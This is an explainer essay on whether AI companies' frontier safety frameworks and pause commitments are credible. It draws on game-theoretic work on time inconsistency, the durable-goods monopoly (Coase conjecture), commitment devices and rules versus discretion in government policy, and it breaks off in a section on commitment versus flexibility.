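# Can AI developers credibly commit to future safety standards?

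## Safety promises and why they are hard to make believable

Many of the few companies that build the most capable AI models have published promises about how they will handle models more dangerous than the ones they sell today. They promise to test for certain abilities, protect the models in certain ways and, in some cases, hold a model back until the protections are ready. Keeping such a promise may prove expensive, and in most cases the company that made it can rewrite it. Economists and game theorists have long studied what makes this sort of promise believable, and much of what they found has little to do with the promiser's honesty.

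Suppose a company promises not to release a model that could talk a novice through making a biological weapon until it has filters that reliably block such help and security good enough to stop a terrorist group from stealing the model. Eighteen months later, the model is ready but the filters aren't, and the company's testers cannot rule out that the model has this ability. Customers are waiting, a competitor looks likely to release something similar next month, and every week of delay costs money. The company can hold the model back, release it and break the promise, or publish a new version of the promise with weaker requirements and release the model in full compliance with those.

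This company is imaginary, but part of its story has happened. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, describes several developers who released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Those developers had safeguards to add, but the situation is difficult when a model is ready before its safeguards are.

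### Frontier safety frameworks

Companies usually put these promises in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that describes how they will test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and what protections they will apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish something similar at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more had joined them by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

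Twelve companies had a safety framework by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research centre GovAI. METR's list names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Some important developers are missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies, found no published framework at the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

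Most frameworks rely mainly on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated protections will be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, worked through an example for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 that shows how such promises get difficult in the details.

The "if" half needs a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the commitment takes effect. Karnofsky's threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person, interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes describe this person as probably having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise; "substantial" might mean above 10 per cent. Nobody can test for this ability directly, because that would mean having novices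 try to build such weapons. Evaluators instead use easier tests, such as hard questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these very likely lacks the harder ability too, but a good result is much less informative. A developer can therefore leave a buffer by starting the protections when the tests suggest the threshold is near.

The "then" half sets out the safeguards, which are protections a developer applies to a model, such as filters against misuse and security against theft. Karnofsky asks for two safeguards. First, even determined users must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from the model, which is hard to achieve because people keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules. Second, the developer must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely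 to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. Karnofsky says a developer that cannot do both should not release such a model, or even keep it in storage, until it can, and that this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.

That last step is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are ready, and it requires the greatest sacrifice to keep. Companies differ on when safeguards must be ready. OpenAI's framework, as catalogued by METR in December 2025, requires them before release at its "High" level and during development as well at its "Critical" level. All twelve companies METR covered described safeguards for released models, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Anthropic gave both kinds of conditions, but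 dropped its pause commitment two months later.

### Who the promises are for

Different audiences want different things from a safety framework. Staff may have joined a company partly because of its safety policy, and they are best placed to notice a breach. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gives its employees an anonymous channel for reporting one. Business customers want to know that the product they build on will not cause a disaster or disappear from the market. Investors worry about a promise to pause because keeping it would mean forgoing revenue at a time nobody can predict.

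Governments have been an audience for safety promises from early on. The Seoul pledges came out of an intergovernmental summit, and in September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. The agreement is voluntary and binds signatories only to the extent that they feel bound, so the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it fairly.

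The public would bear most of the harm if the safeguards failed, yet most people have no contract with the company and own no shares in it. Employees can put pressure on the company by resigning and customers by cancelling, but someone who has never used the product has little leverage and depends on others to hold the company to its word.

### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because the promiser will still want to keep it, or be made to keep it, when the time comes. For example, a builder in a small town who promises to come back and fix any leaks is credible if most of his work comes from recommendations. His customers can believe him without knowing his character if they can see that ignoring a leak would cost him more than repairing it.

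Many promises are hard to believe even when the people making them are sincere. For example, a teacher might announce an exam so that the class will study. By the morning of the exam, the students have studied, and going ahead would only leave the teacher with an afternoon of marking. Everyone in the room would now prefer to cancel, even though the teacher meant the announcement and has learned nothing new since. But students who expect this will not study. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best to announce today is no longer the one the announcer prefers when the time comes to carry it out. A well-known example is the monopolist who sells durable goods and cannot persuade early buyers that the price will stay high.

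The imaginary AI company may be in the teacher's position. Announcing the promise takes almost no effort and immediately brings goodwill, recruits and perhaps more lenient treatment from regulators. By the time the filters are late, the company has already enjoyed those benefits but still faces the full burden of keeping the promise. It is less clear that the comparison holds completely, since an AI developer, unlike the teacher, may really have learned something in the meantime.

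The usual remedy for time inconsistency is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise impossible to break or leaves whoever breaks it worse off. For example, someone who wants to get up early might put the alarm clock across the bedroom, and a smoker who wants to quit might give a friend $500 to keep if the friend ever catches them with a cigarette.

Written promises often contain terms that weaken them, such as an escape clause, which states when the promiser may depart from the promise. A house buyer's offer may lapse if the surveyor finds the foundations sinking, and sellers don't think the buyer dishonest for including that term. Karnofsky's primer suggests an escape clause that would let an AI company stop adhering to its commitments if a rival that does not adhere to them comes close to building more capable models. He offers it as an answer to the worry that careful developers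 will restrict themselves while careless ones race ahead.

A revision right is the promiser's power to change the text of its own promise. Gyms and phone companies, for example, often reserve the right to amend their terms with a month's notice. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, five of them from February 2026 or later. The number of versions alone is not evidence of weakening, since a company can revise a policy to make it stricter or to fix an ambiguity.

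Escape clauses and revision rights both let a company depart from what it first promised, but an escape clause names the condition under which it can do so. Outsiders can judge in advance how likely that condition is, and later argue about whether it has been met. A revision right has no condition to check, so a promise that includes one binds the company only about as much as the company wants to be bound at the time.

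Companies should keep the right to revise their safety policies. Karnofsky describes the early frameworks as experiments and prototypes, and warns that many of today's tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A developer that could never change its 2023 policy might now be running useless tests. But the right to correct mistakes also lets a company drop commitments that have become burdensome. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which has happened, especially if the company gives reasons of both kinds.

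### Meaning it, wanting it and having to

Arguments about safety promises often mix up three questions: whether the company means its promise, whether it will still want to keep the promise later, and whether anyone can force it to keep the promise if it doesn't want to.

Whether someone means a promise and whether they will later want to keep it are separate questions. The teacher was sincere but would still rather cancel. A borrower may take out a mortgage without seriously intending to repay it, then repay it in full because the bank would otherwise take the house. So even good evidence that a company's leaders are sincere is a weaker guide than it seems to whether the company will keep its promises. That evidence is also about particular people, and the executives who sign a framework may have left by the time it binds, or may have been overruled by their board.

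Whether a company will want to keep its promise depends on what it would lose from a delay or an accident and on what its rivals are doing. Forcing it to keep the promise takes someone who has the power to do so and would notice a breach. The conditions for this are poor so far. Bengio and colleagues find that outside assessments of compliance with the frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

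Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends in part on whether the company that built it is "willing (or required)" to hold it back at signs of trouble. Amodei includes both the company's willingness when trouble appears and requirements imposed from outside, but rightly leaves out its sincerity when it made the promise, which matters only to the extent that it lasts.

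### Soft and hard devices

Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that studies how people and machines can work together to achieve things they could not achieve alone, classify commitment devices as "soft" or "hard". A soft device changes the promiser's incentives but leaves every option open. The $500 in the friend's pocket is a soft device because the smoker can still smoke. A hard device removes options. The standard example is an invading general who burns his own boats so that his army cannot retreat, even if it later wants to.

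A soft device works only while the penalty for breaking the promise, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking it. Suppose that releasing a model early is worth $300 million to the imaginary company, and that the penalty is $1 billion. If the company thinks it has a one in four chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is $250 million, and early release still looks worthwhile. Whoever designs the device must therefore guess, years ahead, how much the company will stand to gain from breaking the promise. Reputation is a soft device, since a company that breaks its promise risks its good name. A leasing analogue is another. Like leasing a durable good instead of selling it, this arrangement makes the promiser bear the loss if it later lowers its standard.

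Hard commitment devices remove the option of breaking a promise, so a developer cannot weigh the gain from breaking it against the penalty, but they are difficult for a company to build. A developer could encrypt a model's weights and give part of the key to an outside trustee, so that it could not release that model without the trustee. It could presumably still train another one. A device that does remove the option also removes it in circumstances where it is needed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. The threat was credible because nobody could easily call the launch off, but this would also have made a false alarm very dangerous.

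If-then commitments are also hard to make believable because someone must still judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. At present that is mostly the developer, reading its own test results. If crossing the threshold would trigger an expensive pause, the developer has a reason to read an ambiguous result as falling below it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has made this argument about its own earlier policy. A larger penalty for breaking the promise makes the problem worse, because the developer then has more to lose by admitting that the model has crossed the threshold.

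A company's right to revise its safety commitment causes a similar problem. If the penalty is for breaking the commitment as written, the company can avoid it by changing the text first. To bind the imaginary company whose filters are late, a device would have to restrict changes to the commitment as well as the release.

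## Why a seller of durable goods cannot promise to keep prices high

A baker with no competitors can charge a high price every week because customers eat the bread and come back for more. Someone who sells land, or machines that last for decades, loses a customer with each sale and has to look for the next one among people who will pay less. In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), Ronald Coase argued that this might leave the seller of a durable good with no monopoly power at all. He used no mathematics, and economists have since published proofs, qualifications and refutations of his argument.

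Coase imagined one person who owned all the land in the United States. She sets the price that would bring in the most money and sells to everyone willing to pay it. She then has land left over, and the people who haven't bought would still pay something for it. So she gains by lowering the price a little and selling to some of them, and then by lowering it again. But people willing to pay the high price can see this coming, and many prefer to wait. To sell much today, she has to charge less today. Coase argued that if she can cut the price quickly enough, even her opening price will be close to cost. *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) describes her as competing with her future self, who will offer the same land for less.

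The owner could announce that the price will never fall, but time inconsistency makes the announcement hard to believe, even if she is sincere.

### An example with two selling dates

Suppose a seller can sell on two dates a year apart, and her product costs nothing to make and never wears out. Many buyers each want one unit. A buyer's value is the most he would pay to own the product from the day of purchase onwards, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone values a gain a year from now at a fraction δ of the same gain today. This example uses δ = 0.5, which makes everyone very impatient but keeps the numbers simple.

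A seller who could commit to one price for both dates would choose 0.50. Half the buyers would buy at once, for a profit of 0.25 (counting all the buyers as 1). If she instead planned a high price for the keenest buyers and a lower one later for the rest, the keenest would have a reason to wait. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) reports Nancy Stokey's 1979 proof that a monopolist with perfect powers of commitment does best to charge the ordinary monopoly price and never lower it.

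Without that power, the seller can only announce a price of 0.50 for both dates. If buyers believed her, half of them would buy at the first date. A year later, the remaining buyers would have values between 0 and 0.50. Her best price would then be 0.25, at which half of them would buy. The cut would bring in another 0.0625, worth about 0.03 to her at the first date, so she gains by breaking her word.

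A buyer who values the good at 0.60 and expects the price cut gains 0.10 by buying at once for 0.50. If he waits and pays 0.25, he gains 0.35, which the delay reduces to 0.175. He therefore waits, as would everyone else with a value below 0.75.

To find prices that buyers will believe, one works backwards from the second date. Suppose that everyone with a value above some cut-off *c* buys at the first date. The people left have values between 0 and *c*, so the seller's best second price is *c*/2. The buyer exactly at the cut-off must find it equally good to pay the first price, *p*, or to wait:

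*c* − *p* = δ(*c* − *c*/2), and therefore *p* = *c*(1 − δ/2).

A share 1 − *c* of the crowd pays *p* at the first date, and a share *c*/2 pays *c*/2 at the second. The seller's profit, valued at the start, is

(1 − *c*) × *c*(1 − δ/2) + δ*c*²/4.

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the cut-off at which profit is highest:

*c* = (2 − δ)/(4 − 3δ).

With δ = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.60, the first price is 0.45 and the second is 0.30. The seller earns 0.18 at the first date and 0.09 at the second, which is worth 0.045 after discounting, so her total profit is 0.225. This is a tenth less than she could have earned with commitment. If she started at 0.50 instead, buyers would still expect a later price cut, so only a third of them would buy at the first date, and her total profit would fall to about 0.222.

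The seller loses money because she can also sell at the second date, and she would be better off if something prevented her from doing so. The buyers, who hear her promise, are better off when she can't make it believable. Their combined gain is then about 0.163, compared with 0.125 if she could commit.

### Leasing instead of selling

Coase also saw that the seller could avoid this problem by leasing the product instead of selling it. Bulow (1982) later formalized the argument in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, using a two-period market like the one above.

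In the example, owning the product from today is worth a buyer's full value, *v*, and owning it from next year is worth δ*v* today. One year's use is worth the difference, which is half of *v* when δ = 0.5. If the seller charges 0.25 to lease the product for the first year, everyone with a value of at least 0.50 takes the lease, and she collects 0.125. At the end of the year the customers return all the units, so she again faces every potential buyer. Her best price is now 0.50, and the same half of them buy. That earns her 0.25, which is worth 0.125 at the start. Her total is 0.25, the same as she would have earned with a binding promise.

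A lessor is not tempted to cut her price, because no customer has left the market. The seller who sold at the first date could cut her price to 0.30 and lose nothing on her earlier sales. A lessor who did the same would lease to 70 per cent of customers but earn only 0.21, because her best customers would also pay the lower price. Waldman (2004), in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, attributes the difference to who owns the existing units. A seller ignores how her later decisions affect the value of units she has already sold, whereas a lessor still owns her units, so a lower price reduces the value of her own property.

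### When prices can change often

Coase predicted a much larger loss than a tenth of the monopoly profit, for a seller who can change her price at any moment and has no last selling date. Stokey (1981) solved this case for buyers with evenly spread values, and Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson gave a general proof in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (1985; journal version 1986).

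In Stokey's solution, the first price is √(1 − δ) divided by 1 + √(1 − δ), and profit is half of that. The discount δ now applies to the time between price changes, so it gets closer to 1 as they become more frequent. Suppose a gain a year away is worth half as much as a gain today. With yearly price changes, the seller starts at 0.41 and earns 0.21. With monthly changes she starts at 0.19 and earns 0.10, and with daily changes she starts at 0.04 and earns 0.02.

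A buyer who expects a price cut tomorrow loses almost nothing by waiting a day. Today's price can therefore be only slightly higher than tomorrow's, which can be only slightly higher than the next day's. The seller can't stretch out the decline, because at every date she would rather sell to the remaining buyers soon. As the time between price changes shrinks to zero, she serves the whole market "in the twinkling of an eye", in Coase's words, at a price equal to cost.

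Gul and colleagues proved this under strong assumptions. Their market has so many buyers that no single purchase affects the seller. Each unit costs the same to produce, and no new customers arrive. They also assume that buyers' strategies are stationary, meaning that a buyer decides whether to accept today's price without regard to earlier prices.

If even the least keen buyers value the product at more than it costs to make, the price falls to their value and stops there. Economists call this the "gap" case. In an example by Gul and colleagues, half the buyers have a value of 3 and half a value of 1, costs are zero and δ = 0.5. The seller charges 2 and then 1, and the keen buyers accept the first price because a gain of 1 now is as good to them as a gain of 2 later. If δ rises to 0.99, the first price falls to 1.02. The seller can then charge keen buyers barely more than the others, but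 she still earns a profit on every unit. The result is especially firm in the gap case because buyers' strategies can be shown to be stationary rather than assumed to be. In the "no-gap" case, where some buyers value the product at barely more than its cost, other outcomes are possible.

### A few buyers instead of a crowd

Coase's conclusion depends on the seemingly technical assumption of an enormous crowd of buyers. In *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989) assumed a finite number of buyers instead and found that the conclusion could fail completely.

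If the values are again 3 and 1, but there is only one buyer of each kind, the seller can charge 3 until the keen buyer accepts, and then charge 1. Waiting gains the keen buyer nothing, because the seller has no reason to lower the price until he has bought. With many keen buyers, each could count on the others to buy and bring the price down, but here there are no others. Economists call this the Pacman strategy, after the video game, because the seller eats her way down the demand curve one customer at a time.

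With δ = 0.5, the Pacman seller earns 3.5. She would earn at most 3 by making a binding promise to keep one price or by leasing at a constant rent. Bagnoli and colleagues therefore rejected Coase's result and two other standard results, that leasing always beats selling and that committing to prices in advance is always best.

Montez, in *Inefficient sales delays by a durable-good monopoly* (2013), showed that a market with few buyers can have not only the Pacman equilibrium but also one that fits Coase's prediction. Berbeglia, Sloan and Vetta, in *Bounds on the Profitability of a Durable Good Monopolist* (2014), doubt that either extreme resembles real business, because firms that dominate the market for a durable good seem to earn some profit but not all they possibly could. They trace the extreme results to the assumption that selling can go on forever. They proved that with finitely many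 buyers and a final selling date, the seller earns between one and two times the ordinary monopoly profit, as long as keener buyers buy no later than less keen ones.

One of their examples has four buyers, with values of 100, 85, 80 and 50, two selling dates and no impatience. An ordinary monopolist would charge 80, sell three units and earn 240. The seller with two dates charges 80 and then 50, sells two units at each price and earns 260. The buyer with a value of 85 gains nothing by waiting, because the seller would then face buyers with values of 85, 80 and 50 at the second date, and her best price would still be 80.

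### A seller with a reputation

The other main counter-result still assumes many buyers but drops the assumption that they ignore the past. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989) proved in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* that when the seller can change prices often enough, any profit between zero and the full monopoly profit is possible in equilibrium.

Suppose that buyers expect the seller to follow a path of high prices. If she departs from it, they conclude that she will behave as Coase predicted from then on, and they refuse to pay much more than cost. A surprise price cut would then bring in a few extra sales but destroy most of her future profit, so she sticks to the path. The ability to change prices often, which ruins the seller in Coase's argument, helps her here because it means she would earn so little after departing from the path.

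Reputation can keep prices high only in the no-gap case, where the market never quite closes. If there is a gap, the seller eventually makes a last sale, after which she has no reputation left to protect. Buyers know how she will behave at that point, so they also know how she will behave just before it, and the same reasoning rules out high prices all the way back to the first sale. Reputation is also less powerful when the seller and buyers are impatient or prices change slowly. *Sustainable Pricing in a Durable Goods Monopoly* (Sunakawa, 2012) found that the seller can then sustain only prices between the monopoly level and the level she would charge with no reputation.

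Ausubel and Deneckere showed that buyers' expectations can support a high price, but the same market also has an equilibrium in which buyers expect the price to fall and the seller earns almost nothing, so their result does not prove that reputation solves the problem. Buyers may also suspect that the seller is the stubborn type who never gives a discount, but according to a 2005 result by Inderst, cited in *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, Coase's prediction still holds unless that suspicion is substantial from the beginning.

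### Remedies

Leasing is the classic remedy, but producers can get a similar effect while still selling if they keep the maintenance of their products to themselves. Morita and Waldman (2004), in *Durable Goods, Monopoly Maintenance, and Time Inconsistency*, found that this can reduce or even eliminate the problem.

A seller can also give a best-price guarantee, a promise to refund the difference to earlier customers if the price later falls. In the two-date example, a seller who has sold to half the crowd at 0.50 would like to cut the price to 0.25 and earn another 0.0625. With the guarantee, the cut would also cost her 0.125 in refunds, so she leaves the price alone. Buyers who understand this have no reason to wait, and she never has to pay a refund. A promise to buy the product back at its original price works in much the same way, because after a price cut earlier customers would return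 their units and buy again for less. Both promises are soft commitment devices, and they depend on someone, usually a court, being able to make her pay.

Limits on capacity work differently, by slowing the seller down. If her factory is small, she can't flood the market next month, and keen buyers who don't want to wait for years will pay a high price now. McAfee and Wiseman showed that she won't build a bigger factory later, so long as capacity costs something, however little. Once only a few buyers remain, extra capacity isn't worth its cost. Working backwards from that point, they found that she won't expand earlier either. In the gap case, even when the gap is tiny, she earns at least 29.8 per cent of the full monopoly profit, however often she can change her price.

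Even Coase's landowner faces a limit like this, since she would have to hire and train many sales agents to sell all the country's land quickly. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, had earlier found a similar limit when each extra unit costs more to produce than the last. In that case the seller eventually produces as much as Coase predicted, but she does so more slowly and earns a profit along the way.

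Finally, the seller can make a product that doesn't last. *The Durapolist Puzzle* (Orbach, 2004) describes a monopolist who can make light bulbs that last one year or ten, at the same cost per bulb. She may do better with one-year bulbs, even though customers should pay almost as much for one ten-year bulb as for ten annual replacements. Anyone who buys a ten-year bulb has to worry that the price will collapse while it is still working, and may put off buying. With one-year bulbs, the customers willing to pay the most need replacements before she has had time to lower the price for the others, which gives her a reason to keep it high.

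Karp (1995), in *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture*, confirmed that if the product wears out, the monopolist makes a profit in some equilibria, although Coase's outcome remains possible. But making a product wear out is a wasteful way to make a promise of high prices believable because, as Waldman notes in discussing later work by Bulow, the seller may build in less durability than would be best for society.

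Waldman suspects that Coase's pricing problem is rare in real markets, because firms can often sign contracts about future prices or build a reputation for keeping them high. He expects time inconsistency to do more damage where contracts are harder to write, such as those about research spending or product launches. For example, a manufacturer can promise in writing to refund customers if this year's model gets cheaper, but it is much harder to write an enforceable promise not to make that model obsolete by releasing a better one.

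## Whether safety promises fail for the same reason

An AI company's promise to hold back a model is close to Waldman's hard case, since it concerns a product launch and would be difficult to write as an enforceable contract. Whether it fails in the same way as the monopolist's promise depends on what the company stands to lose. A small economic model makes this easier to see. Its numbers are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

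### What a promise is worth before and after

Suppose a company announces that it will not release its next model without a certain safeguard. It immediately gains *B* from the announcement, in recruits, investors, customers and lighter regulation. The safeguard is late with probability 0.2, and waiting for it then costs the company *L*. If the company releases the model anyway, it loses future trust worth *R*. It also pays a fine *P* if someone detects the breach, which happens with probability *q*.

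Let *B* = 10, *L* = 30, *q* = 0.5, *P* = 1 and *R* = 12. On the day of the announcement, a promise that the company will keep is worth 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, so the company has a good reason to make it and to mean it. Then the safeguard is late. Keeping the promise now costs 30, while breaking it costs 0.5 × 1 + 12 = 12.5. The 10 appears on neither side, because the company has it whatever it does next. It therefore keeps its word only if

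*L* ≤ *qP* + *R*.

An audience that foresees this gives the company nothing for the promise. The safeguard is ready on time in four cases out of five, but in those cases the company would presumably have used it anyway. The promise matters only when the safeguard is late, which is when the company breaks it. The company therefore earns nothing instead of 4, and would give up part of that 4 for a way to bind itself to the promise.

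But if a more trusting audience pays the full 10 and the company breaks its promise whenever the safeguard is late, the promise is worth 10 − 0.2 × 12.5 = 7.5 to the company. That is nearly twice as much as a promise it keeps, so the company has no use for a commitment device.

The cost of waiting also matters. If it is below 12.5, the company keeps its promise without further help. If it is above 50, a company that expected to keep the promise would not make it, because a one in five chance of losing more than 50 outweighs the benefit of 10. A company that makes the promise anyway is bluffing. Between those two figures, the problem is time inconsistency, because the company sincerely wants to be bound today but will want to be free later.

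If the 30 stands for a three-month delay at 10 a month, this company would wait five weeks for its safeguard but not six. So the fact that it waited through short delays is weak evidence about whether it would wait through a long one.

Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement. This is slightly overstated, because a company with future trust worth 30 at stake would wait even without a fine. If only 12 were at stake, however, the fine would have to rise from 1 to 36 to make the company wait, or to 18 if detection were certain.

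The audience must also know roughly what these figures are. A company could face a crippling penalty in a private contract and still fail to persuade outsiders, because they don't know about it. The cost of waiting is even harder for outsiders to judge, since it depends on the company's sales forecasts and debts.

### How far the monopolist is a good comparison

Coase's landowner and the AI company face the same basic problem. Once she has sold to the buyers willing to pay the most, their money no longer affects what price she sets, just as the 10 no longer affects whether the company releases. Both can also lose out earlier because people anticipate what they will do. Land buyers wait, and sensible investors or recruits discount the promise.

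Unlike a broken price promise, which helps buyers, a broken safety promise can hurt people who were never party to the bargain. In the pricing example with two selling dates, buyers gained more from the seller's inability to commit than she lost, so someone who cared about everyone equally would have no reason to help her keep the price high. Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them. In the model, even if releasing without the safeguard did strangers 100 of expected harm, the company would still compare 30 with 12.5. The harm affects its decision only to the extent that courts, regulators or public anger raise *P* or *R* in response.

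A buyer who doubts the landowner's promise can wait and keep his money, which gives her a reason to look for a remedy such as leasing. Members of the public who buy nothing from an AI company have no such leverage. Its staff, customers and investors do, but some of them may not care much whether the promise is credible. A bank that needs a supplier with a written safety policy, for example, may be satisfied once it has the document on file. The company can then collect its 10 for a promise that would fail the test.

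This makes the announcement itself poor evidence. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own, because a signal must reliably accompany the behaviour it is supposed to indicate. A company that plans to break its promise can make the same announcement as one that plans to keep it. Signals that require more sacrifice are harder to fake, but Rosenstock notes that they may be incompatible with competitive success.

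Unlike the landowner, an AI company has competitors, and their actions can change both how much it loses by waiting and how much good waiting does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms. When the firms are level with each other, both pause while their technology is only slightly beyond what is safe, but race once it is far beyond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' positions and their opponents' behaviour mattered to their choices, although this finding came from exploratory analysis of a short, stylised game.

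Finally, an AI company may discover after making a promise that its safeguard doesn't work, or that its model is less dangerous than it feared, so its reasons for lowering a standard are harder to infer than a monopolist's reasons for cutting her price. In the standard monopoly model, the seller learns nothing between the two dates that she could not have worked out at the beginning, so anyone who sees the price cut knows why she made it.

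### Governments as a closer comparison

The classic treatment of time inconsistency in government is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The paper assumes favorable conditions for the government, in which everyone agrees on what society wants and policymakers know what their actions will do and when.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one available at the time, given past decisions and assuming that later policymakers will choose in the same way. They showed that such a policy usually produces a worse result than following a suitable rule, because people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do later.

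One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. Once houses are there, it is better to build expensive dams than to let the houses flood. The government can announce that it will never build the dams, but people know that it will once there are enough houses to protect. So people build houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The government could have avoided this with a law against building there.

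Patents present the same difficulty. After someone has invented a useful machine, the best policy is to let everyone copy it, but few people would invest in inventing if they expected this. Inflation presents it too. Unemployment falls below its natural level only if prices rise faster than people expected. A government that keeps trying to surprise people ends up with high inflation that everyone expects and no less unemployment than it would have had with stable prices.

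The policymakers in these examples are honest and consider the whole future when they decide. The problem arises because nothing makes them take account of how expectations about their decisions influenced people earlier. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds the result surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households, with no greedy despot or conflict of interest.

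This fits AI promises better than the monopoly does in several ways. The public bears much of the loss when the policy fails, the people who must carry out the plan may not be those who announced it, and others may act on a promise in ways that are hard to reverse. For example, a legislature might shelve a safety bill because companies have promised to regulate themselves. If the companies break that promise, the legislature can return to the bill, but perhaps only years later, when the model is already in use.

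The flood plain example also suggests how doubts about a promise can make it harder to keep. Suppose investors don't believe the company would ever hold back a finished model. They finance its data centres on the assumption that every model will launch on time, and the company takes on debts it can service only if that happens. Waiting might then cost the company 45 instead of 30, so it would be under more pressure to release the model, much as the government is under pressure to build dams once there are houses on the flood plain.

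Kydland and Prescott's rules can specify a different action for each set of circumstances, provided that people can observe which circumstances have arisen. If-then commitments are rules of this kind. But if a developer keeps the right to revise its commitment, whoever is in charge when the threshold is reached can decide what to do, which is the discretion Kydland and Prescott warn against.

The comparison is weaker on motives, because the government in their model wants what society wants, whereas a company counts only part of the harm it might do. If waiting cost the company in the model 60, it would not choose to bind itself even if it could, although an unsafe release might do 100 of harm to other people. In that case, solving the company's time inconsistency would not protect the public.

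### Why a company changed its promise

A company may have at least three reasons for lowering a standard it promised to meet. Its incentives may have changed because it has already benefited from the promise and now faces the burden of keeping it. It may have new information about the model or the safeguards. Or its rivals may have done something that makes the old standard more burdensome or less useful. Economists would call only the first of these time inconsistency. A stronger commitment device would help with time inconsistency, but it would make mistakes harder to correct, as Karnofsky feared, and could leave a careful company bound while its rivals went ahead.

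To judge whether a company has new information, we can start with what it wrote when it made the promise. A safeguard that isn't ready on time can hardly count as new information, because a pause commitment is meant for that situation. Commercial pressure can hardly count either if it comes from rivals that were already racing when the company signed. A finding that a particular test gives misleading results more plausibly counts, especially if the original text listed the test's reliability as an open question.

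The timing of a change does not by itself show why a company made it. A company that relaxes its standard two weeks before a launch may be avoiding the cost of delay, or it may be responding to a real discovery, since these tend to come when testing is heaviest, which is often just before launch. Dated test results and minutes from before the decision would show whether the evidence came first. An independent evaluator who has seen the same results and has no financial stake in the launch should be able to reach the same conclusion as the company.

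Outsiders can learn more from a series of revisions than from a single one. People who learn honestly cannot predict which way the next piece of evidence will move them, because otherwise they would have changed their minds already. Some discoveries should therefore make the standards stricter and cost the company money. If outsiders can reliably predict that each standard will weaken as a model approaches it, new information is a poor explanation for the changes. The exception is a company that deliberately started with very strict rules because it knew so little, but it should have said so at the start.

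The extent of a policy change also helps show whether the evidence justifies it. Evidence that a biology test is useless is a reason to replace that test, but not to relax the security that protects the model from theft or to stop testing for biological risk.

Rivals' conduct is easier to check, because much of it is public, but it can matter for two different reasons. A competitor's launch may take customers from a company that waits. This makes waiting more expensive without making an unsafe release any less dangerous, so it only strengthens the temptation to release. Alternatively, the competitor may already have made the same dangerous ability available to anyone, in which case holding back a second model may prevent little harm. A company that makes the second argument should be able to name the rival model and explain what its own safeguard can no longer prevent. It should also be willing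 to restore the old standard if its rivals adopt it. If they do and the company still refuses, it probably had another reason for abandoning the standard.

These causes can easily occur together. A company may learn that a safeguard works less well than it hoped in the same month that a rival launches a product and the company's own costs rise. Outsiders can then ask whether the company would have made the same change to its safety promise if it had lost nothing by waiting.

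### When flexibility is better than a binding promise

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied this trade-off in a model of a person saving for the future. She knows she will later be tempted to overspend, but also that she may have a good reason to spend. If others could verify the reason, she could write it into a contract and avoid the temptation. But only her later self will know how strong the reason is, so any freedom to respond to it also lets her overspend.

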